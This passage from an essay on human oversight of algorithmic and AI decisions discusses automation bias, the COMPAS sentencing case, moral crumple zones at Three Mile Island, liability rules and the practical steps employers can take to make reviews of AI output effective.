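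Green's second argument is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green argues that if the court doubted the scores, it should have examined their quality, because a judge's discretion doesn't make the scores more accurate. The court also upheld the sentence on the grounds that it would have been the same without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use scores if they may only inform decisions that judges would have made anyway.

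Unreliable review can still be better than none. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 100 benefit claims. Officials reverse 30 of these rejections but wrongly reject 10 claims that the algorithm had approved. Their review leaves 80 people without money they are owed, instead of 100. Green's argument matters most if the agency would not have adopted the algorithm without the promise of review, and if officials working alone would have wrongly rejected fewer than 80 claims. He supports the first point with examples but does not measure how oversight rules affect adoption. Most of his evidence is about risk scores and older automation, although the trials with doctors and drafted replies found similar failures with language models.

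Green proposes that agencies explain in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start. For a language model, that evidence could be the share of planted errors that the agency's staff catch. The approval could become a formality too, but a published detection rate would be harder to misread than a promise that a person will review every decision.

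### When the reviewer takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent a failure may still be blamed for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects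 that the public story concentrated on them and largely ignored the people who had designed the controls and run the plant.

The same can happen to someone who reviews a model's output without enough time, access to the sources or the authority to reject it. Meta's explanation of its agent incident may be an example, because it focused on one engineer's failure to check. The concept fits the Georgia murder case less well, because the prosecutor could have looked up the citations.

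People seem to hold a decision-maker slightly more responsible when the advice came from AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between decision-makers and their advisers. When decision-makers followed the advice, human advisers received an average score of about 38 and AI advisers about 35 or 36, so more of the responsibility stayed with the decision-maker when the adviser was an AI. The difference is very small, and the experiment tested selfish and generous choices rather than mistakes at work.

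### Does liability make checking worthwhile?

Protecting reviewers from all blame would give them less reason to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* extends this argument to companies. A company pays the full cost of verifying its AI's output, but other companies share the benefit because they can learn from its tools and mistakes. In the paper's model, companies with little liability for harm leave the checking to others, and in the extreme case nobody checks.

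Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people use an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those told they would have to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors caused by automation bias. Payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment also made people reject more wrong answers. But neither experiment tested the threat of a court case that might come years later, if at all. Many lawyers didn't check their citations even though they already had good reasons to, so liability doesn't help much when people underestimate how often the model is wrong.

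Liability also has to fall on the people who can reduce the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents: the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. If several parties could help prevent it, each needs to bear some of the risk. The book argues that current law applies this principle badly, because the supervisor who approves the last step can be liable even if the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

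Suppose a fault in a drafting tool costs 100 law firms £5,000 each a year, and the developer could fix it for £50,000. The fix would prevent £500,000 of losses a year. If only the lawyers are liable, the developer has no legal reason to pay for it. It might still do so to keep its customers, but only if they can tell that the tool is at fault.

The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) dates the official notice to October 2025. A separate directive on defective products, which EU countries had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injuries and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by faulty software might therefore have a claim against its developer,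 while a client who lost a lawsuit because of an invented case would have to seek compensation another way.

Too much liability can also cause harm. If the accountant from the earlier examples had to pay £2,000 for every error that cost her client £500, she would check every letter even when the model got only 1% of them wrong, and the checks would cost more than the losses they prevented. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) uses a theoretical model to study a related problem in medicine. If an AI system is less accurate for one group of patients and doctors are liable for its errors, they may stop using it for that group, even though the liability was meant to protect those patients. Requiring equal accuracy for everyone may not solve this, because developers in the theoretical model often comply by making the system worse for the other group.

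### What employers can do

An employer decides how much checking is possible when it sets the workload. A reviewer who has six hours a day and needs ten minutes to check an application properly can review 36 a day. If her employer sends her 120, she has three minutes for each, regardless of the company's policy on careful oversight. The employer can hire more reviewers, send her fewer applications, or decide openly which ones nobody will check.

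A firm can test whether the reviews are working by rechecking a sample of approved letters. Suppose a second person rechecks 200 letters approved last month and finds errors in three. That suggests an error rate of 1.5%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%. If she catches only 80% of errors, the best estimate rises to about 1.9%. Repeating this every month would reveal a large decline in checking, but not a small one.

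Records are more useful when they show what the reviewer did. A reviewer can tick a box marked "reviewed" without reading anything. A record that a lawyer opened each case in a database, or that a doctor compared two lists of drugs, takes more effort to fake. It also protects a careful reviewer if something goes wrong, because it shows how much time and information she had.

Letting colleagues see how somebody uses AI may help too. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people learning to program worked alone with an AI assistant, with a partner while using a personal assistant, or with a partner and a shared assistant whose conversation both could see. Those who shared an assistant felt significantly more responsible for understanding its suggestions than either of the other groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. People who worked with a partner tended to submit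 less AI-generated code. However, feeling responsible and copying less code don't necessarily mean catching more errors, and some employees may hide their use of AI from colleagues.

Training is the most common measure and the easiest to document, but the evidence that it works is weak. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. The doctors in Lahore who had been trained in AI still did much worse when its advice was faulty. That trial had no untrained group, though, so the course may have helped somewhat. Practice with planted errors seems more promising than a lecture about bias.

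Pressure to use AI can work against all of these measures. Workers in Lee and colleagues' survey gave lack of time as one reason for not thinking critically. At Three Mile Island, managers had told workers to test valves and record the tests in a way that saved time and money, and somebody left a crucial valve closed after a test. Nobody appears to have run a trial of how targets for AI use affect the number of errors people catch. But an employer that counts the documents its staff produce with AI, and not the errors they find, gives them a reason to skip the review it requires.
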